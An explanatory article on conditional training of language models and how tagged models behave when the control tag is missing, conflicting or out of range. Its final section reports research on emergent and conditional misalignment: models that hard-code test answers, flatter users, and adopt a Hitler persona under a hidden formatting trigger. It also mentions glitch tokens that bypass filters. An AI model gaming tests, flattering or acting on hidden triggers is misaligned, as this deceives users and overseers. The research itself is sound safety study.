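# What conditionally trained models do when the control variable is missing, conflicting or out of range

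## Conditional training and the ways a control variable can fail to apply

In conditional training, each example used to train a machine-learning model carries a label that describes it, such as the website a text came from, a score for its quality, or the total reward that an agent went on to collect. After training, the user supplies a label and the model produces output to match. Any such label is a control variable. Researchers have steered text generators with explicit labels since at least 2017, and a parallel line of work trains agents for games and robots by giving them a target return, the total reward they are to achieve.

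Conditional training works when the user asks for something that the training data contained. But users also omit the label, put it before a text that contradicts it, or ask for something outside the range of the data, such as text less toxic than any sentence in the corpus. Good results on ordinary requests do not show how the model will behave in these cases.

### From next-token prediction to conditional training

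A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that predicts the next token from the preceding ones implicitly defines a distribution over whole texts. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a loss, the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training corpus. The model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted distribution, appending it, and predicting again.

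Conditional training adds a condition c to every factor, so that the model learns p(x | c) instead of p(x). In the most common version, the developer puts c at the front of the input as a tag, which is a token or short piece of text, and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters this way on 140 GB of text. The first token of every training sequence was a code for its domain, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Further codes could follow, including the star rating of a review. Given the prompt "A knife", the model produced a passage with a spider and a scream under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the reviews code.

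A small calculation shows what the tag contributes. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, imagine a corpus that mixes two sources f, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without source labels has to guess the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average weighted by that guess:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

A few Reddit-like sentences in the context shift the weights, and the output drifts towards Reddit. Supplying f as an input means the model doesn't have to infer it. If the tag is then missing, the ideal output would be the weighted average in the formula, but training on tagged text alone does not ensure that the model produces it. CTRL, for example, was always given a code during training, so it never had to infer f.

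### The running example: one good tag, one bad tag

Korbak, Shi and colleagues used the method to make a model less toxic in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, split them into sentences, and scored each sentence with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Sentences that scored below roughly 0.00056 got a "good" tag in front and the others got a "bad" one, except for about 1% that got neither. This threshold was so strict that only about one sentence in twenty counted as good, and much harmless text was tagged as bad. They then trained a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on the resulting 3.32 billion tokens.

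Korbak and colleagues then prompted the model with the good tag, took 4,096 samples and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the same architecture with standard training, about thirteen times as much. Filtering out toxic documents also lowered toxicity. However, the study also covered leaks of personal data and violations of Python's style rules, and on two of the three tasks filtering considerably reduced the model's general ability. Conditional training reduced it only a little, presumably because the model still learned from the bad sentences. One reservation is that Detoxify both assigned the training tags and scored the results.

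Every sample behind the figure of 0.0011 began with the good tag, and the sampling software then set the probability of both tags to zero so that the model could not generate the bad tag partway through. The good tag also came first in the comparison with GPT-3 and in the attacks with hostile prompts. These results therefore measure the model under a single condition, which appeared many times in training.

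The experiment is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but developers still train with tags, some more for faster learning than for control. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes prepending the website's name to each document for the first 90% of training and using plain text for the rest. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with fine-grained metadata prepended to its documents needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of standard training, but coarse labels gave no noticeable gain. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on a five-step scale and prepended the grade to each one. A model of 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, with grades on only the maths and code portion of its data, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 without grades. Applying the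 same method to a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens raised one coding score by 10.3 points and lowered another by 4.7.

Other papers use tags for safety and control. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special warning token at 5% of positions in unsafe documents and never in safe ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when interventions from that line of work begin. Castillo and colleagues replace Korbak's two tags with 844 semantic features, which enter their three-billion-parameter model through a separate encoder. The model can use the encoder's output when processing text, but the text cannot change that output.

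### Missing, conflicting and out of range

A control variable is missing when the input has no value for it where training examples had one. The model's behavior in that case is its default. But the model may still receive a value when the user omits one. According to OpenAI's current documentation, several GPT-6 models run at medium reasoning effort if the request omits the setting; the interface supplies an ordinary value. The model of Castillo and colleagues supplies its own value by predicting the features of the next stretch of text and conditioning on that prediction. The case is harder when nothing supplies a value and the network receives an input without the tag.

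Two conditions conflict when they call for incompatible outputs, and a condition can conflict with the text in the same way. For example, if the good tag is placed before a half-finished insult, the tag calls for a civil continuation and the text for an uncivil one. Conditions do not conflict merely because they never appeared together in training. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL its politics code and an opening in French, a combination they did not find in the training data, and the model wrote a French post about American politics. Many texts could satisfy both conditions, so it makes more sense to treat the pair as one value that was absent from training, which belongs in the last category.

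An out-of-range value is a value of the control variable that no training example had. In the running example, a user cannot express one without adding a tag. The "good" tag covers every sentence that scored below the toxicity threshold, from barely acceptable to spotless, so a user who conditions on it is requesting a typical sentence from that group. If Korbak and colleagues had written the toxicity score itself in front of each sentence, a user could have typed a number lower than any the classifier gave.

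### What the training loss leaves open

These cases all arise because the training loss evaluates the model only on contexts and conditions that occurred together in the data. The loss is an average over training examples, so if a condition c′ never occurred, no term contains p(x | c′), and the model's behaviour under c′ does not affect the loss.

Two models with the same training loss can respond differently to a control value outside the training range. Suppose both are trained on a corpus with formality grades from 1 to 5. One learns a trend, in which each step up means longer words and fewer contractions, while the other learns five separate styles without learning their order. Given a grade of 6, the first will probably write something more formal than anything in the corpus, but the second may write anything at all.

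A tag and a context can each be common in the training data but never appear together. The loss then doesn't constrain how the model handles the combination, just as it doesn't constrain how the model handles a new tag. Developers can close some of these gaps by changing how they lay out the data. Korbak and colleagues tagged each sentence separately, so their training documents included sentences tagged as good that came after sentences tagged as bad. A single tag per document would have provided no such examples.

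Outside the conditions that training covered, a model's behaviour depends on its architecture, on how the control variable enters the network, and on whatever else the model has learned. The output can still be coherent. CTRL's training data included articles preceded by their web addresses, and Keskar and colleagues tested the model with invented addresses. A CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text naming Bush and Blair when it carried a date in September 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The model had learned how addresses relate to articles and roughly which names go with which years, although Tony Blair had been out of office for nearly three months by September 2007.

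### Where the range ends, for each form of control variable

The form of the control variable affects whether "out of range" has a clear meaning and, if it does, how far out of range a request is.

CTRL's domain codes are unordered categories, so a code can be out of range only by being a new category. If the new category has its own token, the network looks up that token's embedding, a vector of numbers that no training example has given a meaning. *GlitchMiner* (2024) summarizes what is known about tokens that were rare or badly handled in training. They can trigger repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated output, and sometimes bypass content filters. *MUTANT* (2025) searches for such tokens by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the data, averaging their embeddings, and looking for real tokens close to that average.

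A sensible starting value for a new token's vector does not always prevent a model from getting worse at first. When Korbak and colleagues added the good and bad tags to a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining, they set the new embeddings to the mean of all the others plus a little noise. Alignment and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training. It is also not always obvious which tokens are untrained. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that some special tokens expected to be untrained showed signs of training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models print them as normal text.

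**Ordered bins** are control values with a ranking, and a value is out of range when it lies a step past the last one. The five grades of Cui and colleagues run from low to high. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models with three levels of reasoning, which the developer sets with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at low, medium and high without tools. Training on these three levels does not determine how the model behaves at a fourth, such as "very high", although it will accept the phrase because both words are familiar. Even within the range, a higher level does not always produce a higher score. On a benchmark of airline customer service, the smaller model scored 32.0% at low, 42.6% at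 medium and 38.0% at high.

A control variable given as a raw number can fall outside the range seen in training or into a gap within it. Target returns are the classic example. Among language models, *HRBench* (2026) includes prompts that ask the open model Seed-OSS to manage a thinking budget in tokens, from 0 for easy problems to 4,096 and more for hard ones. The way the number is encoded makes a large difference. If a developer feeds it through a linear layer, doubling it moves the input twice as far along one direction, possibly beyond the range the later layers were trained on. If the developer writes it as digits, the doubled value is a new arrangement of familiar tokens, which the model may or may not have learned to treat as a quantity.

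**Natural-language descriptions** include system prompts and the one- or two-sentence critiques that Cui and colleagues tried in place of grades. Nobody can list the values that training covered, so the range has no clear boundary. A request in ordinary words can still describe a kind of text that no training description matched. Cui and colleagues stayed close to the training descriptions by having a language model write their test-time critiques from real examples of the training critiques. Some evidence also suggests that a description's wording is a poor guide to its effect. Castillo and colleagues tried to set their 844 features from a one-sentence description of the desired behaviour, by matching it to the written description of each feature. The resulting settings had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with settings fitted on labelled text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A learned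 correction raised this to 0.41.

**Vectors added to activations.** A steering vector is a direction that the user multiplies by a steering strength and adds to the model's internal activations to push its output towards some trait. Training normally includes no such additions, so every strength other than zero is technically out of range. A more useful boundary is the range of activations that ordinary text produces. A large enough addition moves the activations outside that range, but the steering strength alone doesn't show when this happens.

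### Safe, predictable, testable

Three questions apply to each of these cases: is the model's behaviour safe, predictable and testable? It is safe if the output is no worse, on the trait that the control variable governs, than the operator would accept under a normal label. For the running example, the two published averages provide a rough scale. An average of 0.0011 for untagged text would be reassuring, while 0.0141 would mean the tags had no benefit for people who forget them. The behaviour is predictable if someone who knows the training set-up can say, before running the model, which way the output will move and roughly how far. It is testable if an experimenter can produce the case on purpose and has a measurement that still works there.

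Refusing the request meets all three criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not support a reasoning effort of "none", and a request that sets it gets an error message instead of an answer. When the request does reach the network, it can meet some criteria and fail others. An untrained tag is easy to test, since one only has to insert it, but its effect is very hard to predict. If the request is for text cleaner than anything in the corpus, the direction of the effect is easy to guess, but an improvement may be hard to measure because a classifier that already scores the good samples near zero has little room to register it.

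## What a model does when the tag is left out

A tag can go missing because a user forgets it, a developer doesn't know the format, or a program strips it from the prompt. The model still has to predict a next token, and how it does so affects the quality of the output and determines how much control the developer keeps.

### Averaging, inference and unfamiliarity

One possibility is that the model averages over the tags it knows. The probability of a text x is then

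p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c)

where p(c) is the share of the training text that carried tag c. Take a corpus in which 4% of the text has a toxic tag and 96% a clean one, and a model that writes toxic text 90% of the time under the toxic tag and 1% of the time under the clean tag. If it averages, its default rate is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 4.6%.

The model may also infer the missing tag from the text so far, as in the example of Wikipedia and Reddit. Bayes' rule then replaces the fixed weights p(c) with weights proportional to p(c) · p(opening | c). Suppose the prompt opens with words that are 20 times more likely under the toxic tag. The weight on that tag rises from 4% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.96), about 45%. If the rate of toxic output under each tag stays the same, the overall rate rises to about 41%. The same untagged model then produces toxic output nine times as often after a hostile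 opening as it does with an empty prompt, without any fault in the network.

Alternatively, if every training example had a tag, untagged input falls outside the training distribution, and the output may get worse in ways that neither calculation predicts.

These accounts lead to different predictions. The averaging formula gives the distribution of the whole corpus, which is also what a model with standard training learns, so a model that averages well should match a standard model in competence and toxicity. If the model instead infers the missing tag from the prompt, its default behavior should vary with the prompt's content and length, because a short prompt carries little evidence about the tag. If the problem is that untagged text is unfamiliar to the model, it should do worse than a standard model even on long prompts, and training on a modest amount of untagged text should fix this.

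### Competence without the tag

The best evidence for unfamiliarity comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Its method, MeCo, drops the website names for the last 10% of training, called the cooldown. To check whether the cooldown mattered, the researchers also trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a website name on every document throughout training, then tested it without names. It averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model with standard training and 56.7 for MeCo. Repeating the last tenth of standard training on different data moved the average by only about 0.1, so the 5.4-point gap from standard training is unlikely to be noise.

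The losses varied widely between tests. The score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and the score on the harder of two science tests fell from 42.7 to 28.8. Those two account for about three quarters of the total loss. A test of physical common sense lost only 1.4 points, and the score for truthfulness rose from 35.2 to 41.0. An averaging model would have lost nothing. A failure of inference also fits poorly, since the five worked examples in each prompt gave the model plenty of text to infer from. Unfamiliarity fits best of the three, although it doesn't explain why two tasks suffered so much more than the rest.

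Developers can get a model used to missing tags in two ways. They can end training with a cooldown on untagged text, or they can use tag dropout, which leaves the tag off a share of examples throughout training. With the same 10% of untagged text, MeCo's cooldown averaged 56.7 and dropout 56.4. A cooldown of 20% did about as well, at 56.8, and one of 30% slightly worse, at 56.2. Dropout has the practical advantage that every intermediate version of the model can work without tags, whereas with a cooldown only the finished model can.

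After its cooldown, the MeCo model's default looks much more like an average. Without worked examples or a website name, it scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA. When the question was preceded by the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6, and with the name of a trivia site it scored 60.9. The untagged score also fell between the other two on the other three tasks compared. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that mixes good and bad sources, though averaging probabilities doesn't guarantee that accuracy will land in between.

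Korbak and colleagues also used dropout, at a much lower rate. They left about 1% of sentences untagged because of how they measured general ability, which was by comparing the model's predictions with untagged text written by GPT-3. They put a good tag at the front of each sample, but later sentences in longer samples had none, and they suspected that this unfamiliar format was worsening the model's results. Leaving 1% of sentences untagged improved the measure slightly and did almost no harm to alignment. This result concerns sentences in the middle of a document that opened with a good tag, so it doesn't settle what happens when the good tag is missing from the start.

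### Familiar gaps and short prompts

Tag dropout makes missing tags familiar, but a model may still be bad at inferring what the tag would have been. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, isolated this problem with artificial languages. Their grammars build a sequence in five steps, each with two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars. The metadata recorded which set was used at each step, and the researchers revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. For the models trained with metadata, half of the training sequences carried these labels and half had blank filler tokens instead, so missing labels were routine.

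At test time, each model got filler tokens and the beginning of a sequence, which it had to complete grammatically. When the beginning was five tokens long, the model trained without metadata succeeded 81% of the time, the model trained with three labels succeeded 7% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never succeeded. With ten tokens, their success rates were 83%, 88% and 74%, respectively. By 25 tokens, all the models were above 80%.

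Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the rule choices from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels. The gap had largely closed by 50 tokens. One plausible reason for the early gap is that having a label in half of the examples removes much of the pressure to identify the grammar from the text alone.

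The failure occurred even under lenient scoring, which accepted any sequence that some combination of the rule sets could produce. A model would have passed by picking at random one grammar that fit the prompt and sticking to it. A developer who checked the default by average next-token loss would have missed the problem, because without labels that loss was about the same for all the models, presumably because only a few tokens of each sequence come so early. The setting is artificial, and with a single token of prompt even the model trained without metadata failed, so the exact prompt lengths are a poor guide to English.

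Experiments on real web text show the same pattern, with much smaller effects. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with different kinds of metadata between a pair of marker tokens. They left the markers empty for 10% of documents and used the same empty pair to test the models without metadata. When the prompts contained five worked examples, training with full web addresses raised the average over nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.8. With no worked examples, the average was 46.9, barely better than standard training.

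The model trained with quality scores did worse, scoring 45.8 without worked examples, 0.9 points below standard training. With five examples it matched standard training on average but still trailed on CommonsenseQA, at 41.0 against 45.1. Writing "Quality Score: 5" in the empty slot raised the CommonsenseQA result to 44.3, so the model had the knowledge but used it less well when the prompt left the score out. These differences are small, and Fan and colleagues didn't reproduce the gain reported for MeCo, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

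*Beyond URLs*, the follow-up from late 2025, kept the 10% dropout and again tested with an empty slot. The untagged average reached 47.3 with finer-grained quality scores but stayed at 46.6 with coarse ones, so a poor default isn't inherent in quality labels. The study also placed the metadata after the document. The model then learns to predict the label from the text, so a prompt without a label has the same form as its training input. Detailed descriptions of topic and format, placed last, also reached 47.3. However, a label at the end of a text can't steer what comes before it.

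### What absence comes to mean

If a developer leaves some examples untagged, the model can learn the absence of a tag as another condition. The weights in the averaging formula should then come from the untagged examples rather than the whole corpus, so which examples go untagged matters as much as how many. Classifier-free guidance, a method for strengthening a condition, uses this untagged mode as its baseline.

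With the corpus from the worked example, the default depends heavily on which text the developer tags, even among models that could behave identically when the user includes the clean tag. If the developer tags both kinds of text but leaves off a random tenth of the tags, the untagged text has the same mix as the corpus and the default stays at 4.6%. If the developer tags only toxic text and catches nine tenths of it, the untagged text is nearly all clean and the default falls to 1.4%. If the developer tags only clean text, and again catches nine tenths of it, all of the toxic text ends up in a small untagged pool and the default rises to 27%.

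Korbak and colleagues chose their untagged 1% at random, so the averaging account predicts that their model's untagged output would be about as toxic as the standard model's, 0.0141 rather than 0.0011. Their training loss covered the tags, so the model also learned to predict them. If it is given no tag and isn't blocked from generating one, it should usually begin by writing its own, choosing the good or the bad tag about as often as each occurred in training. It then writes text to match the tag, which is the process the averaging formula describes. If the software blocks both tags, the model has to rely on what it learned from the untagged 1%. MeCo and the models of Fan and colleagues can't supply their own labels this way, because their training left the metadata out of the loss.

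### Toxicity with and without the tag

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, measured the toxicity of the same models with and without the tag. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. About 4.1% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher, and 34.6% scored below 0.1. In their main version, INST, they gave 90% of the samples in each of these groups a tag in plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They never tagged the 61% in between, and in total 65% of the training samples had no tag.

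A second version, MEDA, used a number instead ("toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5") and tagged only half of the clean samples. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard model and a model on filtered data, in which they replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or higher with a less toxic one.

They then gave each model about 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and generated 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, so a value of 0.36 means 36% of the openings, not 36% of the continuations.

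| Parameters, training samples | Standard | Filtered | MEDA, no tag | INST, no tag | MEDA, non-toxic tag | INST, non-toxic tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 357 million, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
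| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.28 | – | 0.30 | – | 0.11 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the tag is left out. Averaged over the four smaller models, INST lowered this measure by 61% with the tag but only 8% without it, less than half the reduction from filtering. Without the tag, the INST models were still no more toxic than the standard ones. On five language benchmarks, which Prabhumoye and colleagues ran without tags, INST stayed within about 1.3% of the standard model at every size. Two thirds of the training samples had no tag, so untagged prompts were similar to most of the training data.

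The toxicity results seem at first to be hard to reconcile with the averaging account. Tagging removed 90% of the toxic samples from the untagged pool. Those that remained were 0.41% of the corpus, and the pool was 65% of it, so only about 0.6% of the untagged samples were toxic, compared with 4.1% of the whole corpus. If leaving out the tag simply makes a model imitate the untagged pool, INST without its tag should have been nearly as low in toxicity as the filtered model.

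But the tags also removed clean text from the untagged pool. After INST had tagged 90% of the samples scoring below 0.1, about 94% of the remaining untagged samples scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Text in that range can still make a model more toxic. When Prabhumoye and colleagues filtered out everything above 0.4 instead of 0.5 from their smallest model's data, the reduction in toxicity grew from 18.5% to 30.8%, and with a threshold of 0.35 it reached 36.8%.

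It therefore makes sense to recount with a lower threshold. The strict filter removed the samples that scored 0.4 or higher, which made up 8.1% of the corpus, and their share of each untagged pool can be calculated from that figure. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained versions of INST that tagged 50% or 11% of the clean samples instead of 90%, and these versions help test the idea. The reductions below are averages over the four smaller models.

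| Model | Untagged samples scoring 0.5 or higher | Untagged samples scoring 0.4 or higher | Reduction without tag | Reduction with non-toxic tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.1% | 8.1% | – | – |
| INST, 90% of clean samples tagged | 0.6% | 6.7% | 8% | 61% |
| INST, 50% tagged | 0.5% | 5.5% | 10% | 56% |
| INST, 11% tagged | 0.4% | 4.7% | 10% | 44% |
| Filtered | 0% | 4.1% | 17% | – |

Counted this way, the untagged pool of the main INST model was only a little cleaner than the corpus, so one should expect a small improvement. MEDA tagged half of the clean samples, so its untagged pool had the same make-up as the 50% version's, and its reduction of 11% is consistent with this. The non-toxic tag marked only the cleanest third of the corpus, which largely explains why it worked so much better than leaving the tag off. Developers also face a trade-off, because tagging more of the clean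 text makes the tag work better but leaves less of it to shape the default.

One comparison still doesn't fit. The 11% version had an untagged pool almost as clean as the filtered model's data (4.7% against 4.1%), yet it achieved only a 10% improvement, compared with 17% for filtering. The obvious difference is that the INST model had read the toxic samples. Most of them came with a toxic tag, but the tag was a short phrase in front of 2,000 tokens. After a few sentences, the text itself shows that it is toxic, and the tag adds little to the prediction. So the model probably learns that hostile sentences follow hostile sentences, with or without a tag, and continues untagged hostile prompts in the same way. Behaviour that a model learned under one condition and shows when that condition is absent is called leakage.

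Leakage is one possible explanation, but the model may also have learned to be toxic without a tag directly from the tenth of toxic samples that never had one. Even the smaller training runs included about 400,000 of these. Training another model with a tag on every toxic sample would distinguish the two explanations. If its untagged output were still worse than the filtered model's, leakage would be the likely cause. Model size may also matter. At 8.3 billion parameters, untagged INST reduced toxicity by 13% and filtering reduced it by 20%, so INST achieved a larger share of filtering's benefit than it did in the smaller models, though this result comes from a single training run.

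Korbak and colleagues note that Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model described good results for toxicity from adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text. But as the table shows, a model can do well with the tag and behave in almost any way without it.

### Tagging only the harmful text

If a model handles a missing tag as it handled untagged training examples, the safest arrangement should be to tag only harmful text. A user who supplies no tag is then asking for ordinary, unflagged text. *Safety Pretraining* takes this approach, inserting a warning token at random positions in unsafe documents. The user never supplies this token. The model learns to predict it, and a search procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions during generation. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations, checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each, and discards the half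 where it is most likely.

Because the warning token appears at only 5% of positions in unsafe text, its absence is weak evidence of safety at first but becomes stronger as the passage continues. An unsafe passage has a 36% chance of containing no warning in its first 20 tokens and a 5% chance of containing none in its first 60. For an ideal model, 60 tokens without a warning would roughly cancel the evidence from an opening that was 20 times more likely in unsafe text. A short prompt would not provide this protection. Real networks may not draw this inference, and the results of Higuchi and colleagues are a reason for caution.

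The plan also relies on finding the harmful text. Anything the classifier misses goes into the untagged pool and teaches the model that such text is normal. *Safety Pretraining* scored documents with two classifiers and used the higher score, to miss as little as possible.

Their main result is a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. The tag can't be credited with the whole fall, because the same model was also trained on filtered data, 100 billion tokens of harmful web text rewritten with explanations of the harm, dialogues in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, and educational texts on moral questions. All of these can make a model safer even when the tag isn't used.

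*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* separates the ingredients more fully. It compares 1.7-billion-parameter models that received these interventions from the start of training, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Until the interventions began, the models trained only on safe data. The researchers trained one set of models with the warning token and another with only the rewritten text and refusals. They generated text both with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag.

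Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those that began the interventions after 20% or 60% of training. With SafeBeam, it was best to begin them at the start of training. This may be because SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the warning token and harmful text, which takes time to learn. The models' internal activations support this explanation. Starting early made it considerably easier for a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text when the training data included the warning token, but only slightly easier when it didn't. So the token itself affects what the network represents, though this doesn't necessarily make the output safer under ordinary sampling.

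The timing also changes how much rewritten text and how many refusals a model is trained on, so it is hard to tell what caused the results under ordinary sampling. The researchers note that more of this material did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity alone can't explain the pattern.

The models trained only on safe data were the least safe under ordinary sampling. This seems to contradict Prabhumoye and colleagues, whose filtered model beat their untagged one, but the two studies compared filtering with different things. Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the toxic text word for word and put a label in front of it. The later study replaced much of the harmful text with explanations and refusals, and tested how the models handled harmful requests. A model trained only on safe text has had little chance to learn to refuse them. The two results suggest that a label alone does little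 to improve untagged output, and that rewriting the text behind the label may do more.

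## Training unwanted behaviour under a prompt that is later removed

Tags usually go missing by accident, but in inoculation prompting the developer leaves the tag out on purpose. The developer trains a model on examples of bad behaviour, each preceded by a prompt requesting that behaviour, and then deploys the model without the prompt. Ordinary users therefore get the model's default behaviour, which should be good if the model has associated the bad behaviour with the prompt.

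Developers keep bad examples in the training data because a model can often learn something useful from them. A program with a security hole can still be well documented. If most of the examples are flawed in this way, removing them also removes most of the data from which the model could learn to document code.

### Asking for Spanish to get English

Two papers from October 2025 introduced this method, and both called it inoculation prompting. Both apply it to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on these answers also uses Spanish and capital letters in unrelated conversations.

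Suppose the developer wants the model to learn the capitals in the training answers but not the Spanish. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, "You always speak in Spanish", to every training example and leaves the questions and answers unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning, the developer removes the prompt. In tests, the model then almost never answered in Spanish but often wrote in capitals. Training with an instruction to write in capitals had the opposite effect.

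In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After plain fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French once the instruction was removed. This is what we would expect if the examples without the instruction set the default, since they were all in French. In the first test, every example had the instruction, so the default had to come from the model's earlier training. That earlier training also explains why removing the prompt needn't damage the model the way removing website names damaged a model trained from scratch with a name on every document. GPT-4.1 had seen plenty of text without the Spanish instruction before fine-tuning.

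Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, tried the method on cheating. They trained Qwen 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on programs that passed the one test shown in the question by hard-coding its answer. The training prompts asked for such programs. With two of the four prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The examples had presumably taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Suitable prompts also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

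### Why the prompt might absorb the behaviour

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to correct. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the model has to choose between starting its answer in Spanish and starting it in English, and the training example is in Spanish. The pressure that the training loss puts on the model's internal score for Spanish is then

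pressure = 1 − p(Spanish | prompt)

Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the pressure 0.99. The instruction might raise p to 0.95, which cuts the pressure to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. Training then does little to push the model towards speaking Spanish everywhere. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more predictable, so the model still learns them.

This account predicts that a prompt works only if it describes the behaviour, and this is mostly true. On a dataset of insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about writing code for users had no effect if it didn't mention the errors. A meaningless trigger string also failed. They then taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

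Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it inoculated. The two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet several of them worked as inoculations. This is a problem for the theory, because these prompts can't have made cheating unsurprising from the start. The model must have learned to connect the two during training. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery on a maths task, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" reduced it much less.

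A model that learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt during training may not be responding to the prompt's meaning. It could just as well have associated the behaviour with a few of the words, the sentence structure, or the presence of any unusual system prompt.

### Misalignment under harmless prompts

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning that researchers described in early 2025. A model trained only to write insecure code may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues found that training under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment on three datasets, but that telling the finished model that it writes insecure code could bring it back.

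Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) named their paper *Conditional misalignment* after their term for misaligned behaviour that appears only when the input has cues from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, eight times with different random seeds, and asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The models gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate of misaligned answers was especially high under a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness, and the highest rate for any prompt was 31%. The same harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

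A second experiment used 90 questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an odd formatting instruction. Models trained on this data behave normally unless the prompt includes that instruction, in which case they often claim to be Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the added inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then tested the models with the formatting instruction included.

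Without a system prompt, untreated models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Of the ten inoculated models, four never did so and three did so in at most 1% of answers. Inoculation failed completely in one model, which Dubiński and colleagues excluded from later tests. When they restored the training prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above that of the untreated models. The persona also returned under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which is an instruction to do the opposite. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers, although the models differed only in their random seed.

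The choice of inoculation prompt seems to matter a lot. With another prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very close to the original. Dubiński and colleagues present the two results as examples of what can happen, and nobody has shown how to predict which result a given prompt will produce.

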